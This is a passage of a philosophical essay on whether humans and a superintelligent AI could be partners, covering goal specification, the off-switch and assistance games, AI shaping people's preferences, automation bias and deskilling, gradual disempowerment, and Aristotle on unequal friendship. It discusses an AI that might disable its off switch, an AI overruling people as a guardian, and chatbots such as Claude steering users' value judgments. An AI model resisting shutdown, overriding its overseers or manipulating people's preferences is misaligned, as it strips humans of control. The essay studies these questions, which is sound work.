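Human-made goods, cultural variety and chosen purposes can give humans a good life within a civilization, but they are not enough to make it a joint one. Suppose all humans lived on a large, comfortable island that an AI kept supplied but otherwise ignored. They could paint, play chess, speak hundreds of languages and visit their friends. All three goods would survive there, and human lives might be excellent, but nothing beyond the island would depend on the people on it.

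Humans would contribute more if one of the goals they shared with AI was for human lives to go well. Only people can live those lives, so they would be supplying part of the result. But an AI could want humans to flourish without giving them a say in decisions, just as a birdwatcher can want birds to flourish without giving them a say in how a nature reserve is run.

People's knowledge of themselves and their ability to check for errors would be contributions for as long as AI did worse without them, which may not be long. Consent is different because the islanders could not give it. People can consent or refuse only if the AI asks them, and their answer contributes something only if the AI would act differently if they refused. In that case, humans also share some responsibility for what follows, which the islanders could not do either.

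## Humans choosing the ends while AI supplies the means

If an AI asked people for their consent but decided what to propose, people could only accept or refuse its plans. They would have a larger role if they chose the goals and the AI only worked out how to reach them. Licklider divided the work this way in 1960, partly because computers could not yet do people's share, but the best argument for keeping this division with a superintelligence doesn't depend on ability.

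The argument is that being good at reaching goals doesn't give anyone the authority to choose them. A cardiologist knows far better than her patient how to prevent a second heart attack, but she couldn't order him to give up butter even if she were ten times better at cardiology. Human estimates deserve less weight as AI improves, but choosing a goal isn't making an estimate, so people could keep choosing goals however capable AI became.

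Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. People would build objectives and safety limits into the system, which would plan actions to meet them. He compares people's position to that of a boss whose staff are smarter than she is. He doesn't expect machines to want power unless someone builds that desire into them.

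Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also wants machines to serve human ends, but thinks a fixed objective is dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, quotes this warning and concludes that people shouldn't put a specific purpose into the machine at all.

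Both proposals give the AI no say over the ends, so it would be a tool rather than a partner, although in Russell's proposal it would ask questions.

Suppose a government tells a superintelligence to help people live longer. Even before anyone considers how to do it, the instruction leaves at least four value choices open. Does it cover people who aren't born yet? Should the AI raise the average lifespan, or first help those with the shortest lives? Does a year with severe dementia count as much as a healthy one? May people refuse to have their lives extended?

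### Can people settle the ends first?

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor considers how to heal, not whether to. David Hume went further in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, calling reason "the slave of the passions". A man can learn by reasoning that a mushroom is poisonous, but this affects what he does only if he already wants to live. If Hume was right, a superintelligence would reason far better than people do without having any better claim to say what is worth wanting.

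Aristotle supports this division between ends and means less than he seems to. Older translations use the word "means", but his phrase covers anything that contributes to an end, including what the end would consist of. For example, someone who wants a good holiday has to work out what a good holiday would be before buying a ticket. Much of what people call choosing an end happens at this stage.

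John Dewey rejected the idea that people can value an end apart from the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside and the villagers like the taste so much that they keep burning down houses to get more. The pork seems worth having on those terms only if they ignore the loss of the houses. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises Dewey's view as holding that goals emerge during action as provisional "ends-in-view", which people adjust as they see the results.

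Aurel Kolnai went further in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". A woman choosing between a better job and living near her mother is deciding how much each of two goals matters to her, rather than looking for the best route to one goal. Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) explains how she could do this rationally. She can make a vague end more specific, by adding where, when or for whom, until it fits with the other things she cares about.

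This is a serious problem for the division of labour. Suppose a man of sixty wants to live longer. He learns that the surest way is a strict diet that would keep him from eating with his family, and realises that he wanted the extra years mainly for those dinners. Wording his wish more carefully wouldn't have helped, because he didn't know this about himself until he looked at the means. If an AI had worked out the diet and imposed it, he might never have found out, or only after years of eating alone.

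People often leave the means to experts and manage well. A client learns what sort of house she wants from her architect's sketches, and the architect draws new ones. But this works because the client sees the sketches early enough to change her mind. If Dewey and his successors are right, humans can keep choosing the ends only if they stay involved in the means.

### When the goal leaves something out

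*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when people give a machine an incomplete goal and then leave it alone. In the model, people can describe to the machine only some of the features of the world they value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The machine keeps increasing the features in its goal and gives no weight to the rest.

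They illustrate this with a system that recommends videos, but the same formulas can describe the instruction to let people live longer. Suppose people value length of life, freedom, time with family and money for other things. Each gets a score, and the sum of the four scores measures how well people's lives go, but the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Because of that limit, each further gain in one good requires giving up more of the others. The AI is told only about length of life, and it takes equally from the other three.

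| Length of life | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.5 | 3.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the instruction works as the government hoped. People give up a little of everything else for many more years of life, and they are better off. By 7.5 they have lost all they had gained, and at the end they live as long as possible and have nothing else. The scores are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern of gains followed by losses in their own example.

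Their main theorem shows that the machine eventually pushes people below any given level of welfare, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad for people. Second, at least one good that the goal leaves out must be able to fall far enough. In the table no score can go below zero, so the damage stops at 10. Freedom probably has a floor like that, but suffering may be able to worsen without limit.

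The theorem also requires that more of anything included in the AI's goal always counts as better. It doesn't cover an instruction to raise life expectancy to 95 and then stop, though the AI could still do plenty of harm before reaching that target.

With four goods, someone has to set three exchange rates between them, such as how much freedom a year of life is worth. That brings the number of open choices to seven, and people value far more than four things.

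Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine could leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any progress towards the goal is a real gain. But it would have to know what to leave alone, and people couldn't write down everything they value. Alternatively, people could revise the goal often, each time naming the goods that matter most to them at that moment. This is guaranteed to help only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. A superintelligence might have to work very slowly to give people enough time.

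Human employees rarely need such complete instructions. A salesman whose boss tells him to increase sales knows that he shouldn't threaten the customers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI goals with contracts, which also leave gaps, and recommends building AI that treats a community's disapproval of an action as a reason against it. This would probably prevent many crude mistakes, but it would help less with life extension, because no community has customs about how to treat people who are 300 years old.

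### An AI that knows it doesn't know

Russell instead proposes an AI that is uncertain about its own goal. In the "assistance game" that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so both gain when the robot tries to learn it and the human helps by teaching.

Their example is a person who wants paperclips and staples. She can make two items, and the robot, after watching her, can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Her immediate preference is to make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she does, the robot will conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. So a person who knows that the robot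 is learning from her should sometimes act against her immediate preference to make her wishes clearer.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to ask when an AI would let people stop it. Suppose the AI has a plan for extending lives. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it costs them 10. It has these options:

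- If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, which is 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it proposes the plan and waits, people who know what they want will approve the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. It can then expect 0.6 × 10, which is 6.

Waiting for people's answer is best because it gives the AI information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if people are fully rational, an AI that shares their goal never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

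People aren't fully rational, though. If they judge the plan correctly with probability p, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth 10p − 4. That exceeds 2 only if p is above 0.6. In general, when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the AI should wait only if people are more likely to be right than it is. If it becomes 99 per cent sure, people have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, likewise say that deference depends on the AI's confidence in itself and in the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch.

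So this AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't. The original argument was that people have the authority to choose their ends even if they know little. The AI's calculation doesn't include that authority. The more the AI could learn about what people wanted from their messages and purchases, the less reason it would have to ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

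Russell could reply that people also want to make their own decisions, and an AI that serves their preferences must take that into account. This helps somewhat. If the AI is 99 per cent sure and people are right 95 per cent of the time, acting alone is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so the AI would wait if people's dislike of being overruled counted for more than 0.4. But people would keep this veto only as long as the AI judged that they minded enough, and that does not give them standing.

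Private information weakens deference further. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues describe an assistant that writes code to delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the new system does little harm. If the assistant always asks first, the pair can expect a payoff of 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, they can expect 1.75, so a loyal assistant serving a rational user sometimes shouldn't ask. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Giving the human more information can even make an AI with some private knowledge defer less, and a superintelligence would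 have a great deal of such knowledge.

Researchers can now solve much larger assistance games than before. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increased the number of possible goals from about ten to about 10^400. However, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) found that in a repeated version of the game, fast algorithms can guarantee about 63 per cent of the best joint strategy's reward in the long run, but no more unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

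For the life-extension project, learning from behaviour adds two more choices of value, bringing the total to nine. When a smoker wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit, somebody has to decide which the AI should treat as his preference. Somebody also has to decide how bad it is to block a good treatment compared with approving a harmful one, because that determines how sure the AI must be before it stops asking.

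### Options that nobody could have imagined

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer sets aside the question of whether an AI would obey. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes that it is willing and that engineers can make it follow whatever people specify. He argues that people would still find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions. His argument has roughly these premises:

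- A superintelligence will have options that people could not have thought of and that human concepts fit badly.
- Aligning the AI means getting it to do what people want in terms of their own concepts, rather than what it considers good for them.
- People can't give useful guidance about options that their concepts don't fit.

If all this is true, people can either confine the AI to what they understand and lose most of what it could do for them, or let it go further and rely on its judgment where they don't understand.

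Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't imagine, so Conitzer writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. Some humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and are helpless when a disease wipes out the colonies. Others get satisfaction from killing anteaters by any means they like, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. Humans who are allowed only to give information can't explain infection to an ant. Humans who are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal.

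In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand such a trip would have to be quite different from real ants.

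The first premise is plausible, and the second matches how most people talk about alignment. The third is the weakest. A patient can weigh the likely results of an operation without understanding anaesthesia. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may be near the limit of human comprehension, yet people had little trouble deciding they wanted MRI scanners, which depend on it. Ants can't weigh outcomes this way because nobody can describe the outcomes to them, whereas people can understand descriptions of things they have never experienced and ask questions about them.

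Suppose the AI offers to slow down people's bodies so that they live for a thousand years but are awake for no more hours than before. Few people who asked to live longer would have thought of this, but anyone can understand the offer, and most would probably say it isn't what they meant. Or suppose a treatment adds two centuries of life but erases every memory more than fifty years old. People would have to decide whether the patient had lived longer or somebody else had taken her place. These two choices of value bring the total to eleven, and both are well within human understanding.

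This reply limits Conitzer's argument without defeating it. Some options may have no accurate description that a human could follow. The AI would have to simplify those options, and people couldn't check whether it had left out something they cared about. Nobody knows what share of a superintelligence's options would be like this.

Conitzer concedes that people might settle for less than an AI could do. If they allowed only treatments whose effects they could understand, they would miss some benefits, but they might still get cures for most cancers. A government facing a deadly epidemic might struggle to maintain that restraint.

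He also points out that it matters whether there are moral facts. If there are, people may feel more comfortable leaving the ends to a superintelligence, because it would be more likely than they are to discover what is right. But it might discover that humanity should gradually die out. People who accepted its conclusions because it was more likely to be right would have given up choosing the ends and accepted a guardian.

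### When the AI changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran argue that it is unrealistic to assume, as we have so far, that the people giving instructions always want the same things. In their view, people's preferences range from passing urges to lasting values, change over time, and partly form through interaction with tools and other people. An AI that serves someone's preferences for years will also help to shape them.

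This gives the AI another way to succeed. Suppose a woman expects to live to 80 but wants to live to 100. The AI could give her five more years, which would leave her fifteen short. Or it could persuade her that 80 is plenty, which might be much easier. Persuading her would completely satisfy her new wish but do nothing for her original one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models mathematically how an AI can influence a person's preferences. In this model, the same event can score differently depending on which of the person's preferences are used to judge it. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment. Each either can permit influence that seems undesirable or makes the AI too cautious to be practical. So somebody has to choose whether to use the preferences from before or after the AI's influence, and how much influence to allow.

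Chatbots already have some influence of this kind. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The rest read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbot group then gave more priority than the reading group to personal interests, such as achievement, over social ones. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and had almost vanished by the next task. Such a brief effect can't change anyone's character, but a person who makes an important decision right after the conversation may have to live with that decision for a long time.

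People also hand over value judgments willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some worrying cases, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote messages that the user apparently sent word for word. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the moderate and severe cases got more approval than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. But if developers train AI on such ratings, they may be rewarding it for taking decisions away from people.

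Kanwal and Tran would limit AI's influence to changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. This seems like the right aim, but a sufficiently persuasive AI could also produce the endorsement. Even the way researchers ask about preferences affects the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people trained in a particular model of preference gave answers closer to that model. The purpose was benign, and the training helped the AI learn people's goals more accurately, but the same method could be used for other purposes.

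### How much of the role would survive

Humans can keep the right to set broad aims however capable AI becomes, but this right is worth little by itself. The instruction "Let people live longer" is clear and humane, but by one count it left thirteen value judgments to whoever carried it out. A more detailed instruction would settle some of them, but others, like the question about lost memories, would come up only once the AI had found a way to extend life.

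A veto is worth more because people can often recognise an outcome they don't want even if they couldn't have ruled it out in advance, and they don't need to understand how the AI would bring it about. For the veto to work, they have to see the outcome before it becomes irreversible, and the AI has to accept a refusal even when it is confident that they are wrong. An AI built purely on the logic of the off-switch game wouldn't accept such a refusal, so its developers would have to make it respect people's decisions as decisions, and not only as evidence about what they want. Even then, people who used only a veto could reject one plan after another without ever getting what they would have liked best.

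Choosing among options gives people a more active role, but their control depends heavily on who draws up the list. If an AI selects three plans for extending life from a thousand candidates, people have no say about the other 997. They could gain more control by asking rival AI systems for competing lists or by setting the criteria themselves. They could also ask to see rough plans early, as an architect's client does, while there is still time to discover what they want.

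Together, these powers would probably give humans a real say over outcomes that the AI can honestly describe to them, which may include most of what affects their daily lives. They could do little more than forbid anything they can't understand. Even where they understood everything, they would not be the only ones choosing the ends, because people work out many of their goals while looking for ways to reach them. An AI that did most of the looking would strongly influence those goals, even if nobody intended it to.

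## How joint decisions turn into use or guardianship

Two sides can easily share a say over the goals while they want the same thing. When they disagree, one of them usually has to give way, and the main objection to partnership with a superintelligence concerns which one that would be:

1. Partners sometimes disagree.
2. If the human always prevails, the AI is a tool.
3. If the AI always prevails, it is a guardian.
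4. If whoever is right prevails, a human dealing with a far more capable AI will almost never prevail.

If all four claims are true, every obvious rule for settling disagreements leads to a tool arrangement, a guardian arrangement or something very close to one of them.

Partners disagree, and although discussion can settle many disagreements, some will remain when the time comes to act. An AI that always gave way could still persuade people beforehand, as a good civil servant does, but it would have no effective power to refuse them. An AI that always prevailed would be a guardian only if it acted for the good of humans. Otherwise it would be their ruler. The fourth claim is less obvious, but simple arithmetic supports it.

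### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a human and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The human is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 99 per cent, and their errors are independent. On average, the human is right and the AI wrong on 9 questions (0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000), while the AI is right and the human wrong on 99. They disagree on 108 questions, and the human is right on 8.3 per cent of those.

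In general, if the human is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the human is right in this share of their disagreements:

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

| Human right | AI right | Disagreements per 100,000 questions | Human right in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10,800 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 99% | 20,600 | 800 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 10,008 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |

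Even a human who is right 99 per cent of the time should win only one in a hundred disagreements with the better AI.

Someone also has to judge who is right in each disagreement. If the AI judges, the human prevails only by persuading it. If nobody can tell who is right, the most accurate policy is always to follow the AI, which reduces the human's share from 8.3 per cent to zero.

### Ways to rescue the human's share

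The calculation assumes that the human and the AI make errors independently, but changing that assumption doesn't help the human much. If the human also makes half of the 99-per-cent AI's mistakes, the share of disagreements in which the human is right falls from 8.3 to 5 per cent. If the human makes none of the AI's mistakes, that share rises only to 9.1 per cent, the maximum at these levels of accuracy.

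Private information looks more promising. It might make the human right 99 per cent of the time on a subject where the AI is right only 80 per cent of the time, so the human should be right in 96 per cent of their disagreements. But an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time overall can't have many subjects this weak. This one could cover at most a twentieth of all questions, and at that size it would account for every mistake the AI makes. The human could also tell the AI the missing facts, and the AI would probably use them better than the human would.

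The calculation may not apply to questions of value. Suppose a town has to decide whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. An AI may predict the rainfall and the cost far better than the residents can, but there may be no expert who is right 90 or 99 per cent of the time about whether the water is worth losing the valley. If there isn't, that removes one argument for letting the AI prevail, but it doesn't establish who should. In practice, questions of fact and value come mixed together, and an AI that treated the whole dispute as a question about rainfall would end up making the decision.

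The town could instead divide authority by subject. The residents would decide whether to flood the valley, and the AI would decide how thick to make the dam. Each would have the final word on its own subject, even when the other had the better argument. Neither side would always prevail, and the residents' share of authority would no longer depend on being right more often than the AI.

Of these solutions, only dividing authority preserves a partnership, and only if neither side can change the division alone. The AI is still a tool if the residents can take back the design of the dam whenever they like, and it is a guardian if it can take charge of the valley by reclassifying it as an engineering question. Each side must also have authority over some of the goals, not only over means such as the thickness of a dam.

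Dividing authority this way makes joint decisions less accurate. If humans get the final word in a tenth of all factual disagreements, whoever is right, joint accuracy with the 99-per-cent AI falls from 99 to 98.1 per cent. With the 99.99-per-cent AI, errors rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 101 in 10,000. Humans should therefore mostly claim authority over questions of value, where having the final word causes fewer clear mistakes. Even there, they need to understand enough of the facts to know what they are choosing.

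### How people stop checking

A partnership can also end without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose an official who is right 90 per cent of the time reviews 50 recommendations a day from an AI that is right 99.99 per cent of the time. She will disagree with about five of them every day, but when she disagrees, she will be right only about once every 222 working days. After a few months of being wrong, a sensible person would stop objecting, and soon afterwards she would probably stop reading carefully.

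Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of it, following bad advice despite contrary evidence and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. An official who approves a superintelligence's plans could easily show both. She might accept a harmful plan, and she might fail to ask about a danger the AI hadn't mentioned.

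*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Training in AI literacy may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had taken such a course.

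People can also defer too little. The clinicians in the kidney trial of GPT-5 mostly erred this way, perhaps because they had written down their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. Doing that takes as much work as making the diagnosis without AI, so people under pressure to save time are likely to skip it.

### Losing the skill to check

Even brief reliance on AI can affect how people work alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

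That gap was probably overstated, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying. A second experiment instead screened participants with a test beforehand. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while the rest solved 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

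The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether people lose a skill they have used for years. The people with AI may just have had less practice.

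The best-known evidence about experienced professionals is an observational study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. According to Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, four Polish centres began routinely using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI before and after that change, a total of 1,443 procedures by 19 endoscopists.

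The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance was partly to blame.

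The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. It compares two periods with different patients, and nobody randomly assigned some endoscopists to work without AI throughout. Anything else that changed that winter, such as their workload, could have contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

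A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

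The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Their trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and small growths account for much of the extra detections with AI in other trials. Together, the studies make loss of skill a real possibility, but they don't show whether it is usual or how long it lasts.

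If people lost skill, they would have a weaker case for overruling AI even if the AI hadn't improved. A checker whose accuracy fell from 90 to 80 per cent would be right in 3.9 per cent of disagreements with the 99-per-cent AI, down from 8.3. She would then have more reason to defer, and deferring would give her less practice. Eventually she might be unable to tell whether the AI had a clean record because it made no mistakes or because nobody had noticed them. Kim's *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, a brain scientist's column about working with AI as a colleague, raises the worry that people could become like pets, who get no explanation of what the vet prescribes.

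People can safely lose many skills as long as human experts can still check the work, but there may be no human who can check a superintelligence's work. Regular practice without AI would help preserve some skills, and Liu and colleagues suggest building AI that withholds help when appropriate. If people ask for such an AI, it is like a teacher they have hired, but if it withholds answers for their own good without their agreement, it is behaving like a guardian.

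### Institutions that no longer need people

People also influence decisions through institutions that depend on them. Governments need taxes and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so each has some reason to keep people reasonably content. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove much of this reason without seizing power.

The argument is that humans could lose influence in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and decision-makers. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and ideas can spread even if they no longer help humans stay productive or alive. In politics, a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them, and AI makes it harder for them to resist. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen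 even if each AI system did what its developers intended, because companies and states would still compete by relying less on humans.

Needing people can't be the only reason institutions serve them, since many governments support pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. But those people have relatives who work, and most workers expect to grow old. A commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributes this to the governments' need for them.

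Davidson's essay is the most detailed reply. He accepts that human wages would disappear, but argues that humans would still own the capital, could have AI invest it for them and could tax any income that AIs earned. They would therefore decide what culture was worth producing. He grants that a small elite might gain most of the power, but doubts that the elite would lose it in turn, since a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers could see the danger and agree to stop. He guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose power this way, with AI technically aligned, than through misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power.

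In the discussion of the paper, its authors replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. They compared future leaders to the British king, who has almost no say in how taxes collected in his name are spent. They argued that if government AI served the institution rather than any person, the government's human heads would merely rubber-stamp decisions, while AI that served the person in charge would result in a dictatorship.

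Another participant objected to the comparison with kings. Charles I and Louis XVI fought to keep their power and were beheaded, rather than losing it gradually, which is a good reason to doubt that people would give up power without noticing. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the conflict and organised resistance that might reverse the trend. People may even react before advanced AI arrives, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

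People would probably resist, but they would need leverage to succeed, so they would have to act while the economy still needed their work. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give them time to understand the problem and use AI to address it. That is plausible if they can still judge what the AI tells them.

Davidson would welcome handing decisions to well-aligned AI, and compares leaving humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Most people might do well if AI made these decisions, but even if Davidson is right, the arrangement would be guardianship rather than partnership.

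### Signs that a partnership has ended

The number of times humans overrule an AI is hard to interpret. Few overrulings might mean that people had stopped checking, or that they had checked properly and found almost nothing wrong. Having people record their own answers before they see the AI's would help to show which. A reviewer who judges independently and is right 90 per cent of the time should disagree with even a perfect AI on a tenth of yes-or-no questions. If her recorded answers stop differing from the AI's, she has either become much better at the job or stopped judging independently.

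An organisation could also plant mistakes to test whether its staff catch them. If a hospital inserted 100 wrong recommendations a year and its doctors caught 90, their approval of the other recommendations would be some evidence that those were sound, but it would mean very little if they caught only five. The test covers only mistakes that humans could recognise, and a superintelligence's worst mistakes might look nothing like them.

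Other signs concern what happens after a disagreement and whether either side could still refuse:

| What to observe | The AI has become a tool | The AI has become a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Humans prevail whenever they insist | Humans almost never prevail, or the same plan returns under another name |
| Refusal | The AI's refusals never hold | Human refusals cause delays but change nothing |
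| Division of subjects | Humans take subjects back at will | Subjects pass to the AI and never return |
| Reasons | Humans needn't answer the AI's objections | The AI gives reasons that nobody can test, or none |
| Doing without the other side | Humans can replace the AI as they please | Humans can no longer do the work or afford to stop |

No single sign is conclusive. A patient who always follows her surgeon's advice can still be a partner if her refusal would stop the operation. The clearest evidence that humans have a veto is therefore a case where they reject something the AI strongly recommends and the plan stops. Likewise, the clearest evidence that the AI can refuse is a case where its owners dislike its refusal but accept it. If years pass without either, nobody can be confident that both sides still have the power to refuse.

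## Friendship and partnership between unequals in moral philosophy

A weaker party that can't enforce its refusals may still do well if the stronger party is its friend or accepts that it owes the weaker one justice. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether friendship or justice is possible between very unequal parties. They wrote mostly about kings, gods, slaves, children and animals, and only recently about machines.

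### Aristotle on unequal friends

In *On Friendship*, Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who love each other's character. His word, *philia*, is broader than the English "friendship" and covers families, fellow soldiers and allied states. Useful friends love the benefit rather than the person, so they part when the benefit ends. Friends who love each other's character wish each other well for the other's own sake, and they stay friends as long as they remain good. This kind of friendship is rare, partly because it takes time. Aristotle cites a proverb that people can't know each other until they have eaten salt together.

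Friendship based on usefulness arises most easily between opposites, such as rich and poor or learned and ignorant, because each wants what the other has. It also produces the most complaints, since each side tends to think it got the worse deal. People who hope that humans and AI will treat each other well because they need each other are relying on this kind of friendship.

Friends can also differ in rank, as a father and son or a ruler and subject do. Aristotle thinks that friendship involves equality, so he proposes that love makes up the difference. The better or more useful friend should receive more love than he gives, in proportion to his merit, and this makes the two equal "in a sense". For example, a pupil with nothing to teach his teacher can be more devoted to the teacher than the teacher is to him.

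Power alone doesn't earn this extra love. Aristotle says that a good man won't befriend someone of higher station unless that person also surpasses him in virtue, and that people who are superior in both ways are not easy to find.

Unequal friends tend to quarrel over what each should get. The superior friend expects more because he contributes more, as in a business where those who put more in take more out. The needier friend asks what use a powerful friend is if one gets nothing from him. Aristotle answers that both are right to expect more, the superior friend more honour and the needier friend more help. If the needier friend can't make an equal return, he need only do what he can, as with parents and the gods, whom nobody could fully repay.

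Because of this debt, a son may not disown his father, since he can never fully repay what he owes. A father may disown his son, as a creditor may cancel a debt, though Aristotle thinks few fathers would do so unless the son were very wicked. Still, only the stronger party is free to leave, so this friendship isn't a partnership, however affectionate it is.

Aristotle counts the relationship between a king and his subjects as a friendship between unequals. He argues that a true king surpasses his subjects in every good thing and needs nothing more, so he looks after their interests, whereas a tyrant looks after his own. This argument is weak by itself, since a king who needed nothing might also do nothing. Aristotle later adds that the king has to be a good man, who cares for his subjects as a shepherd cares for sheep. They repay him with honour but have no say in how he rules.

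### When the distance is too great

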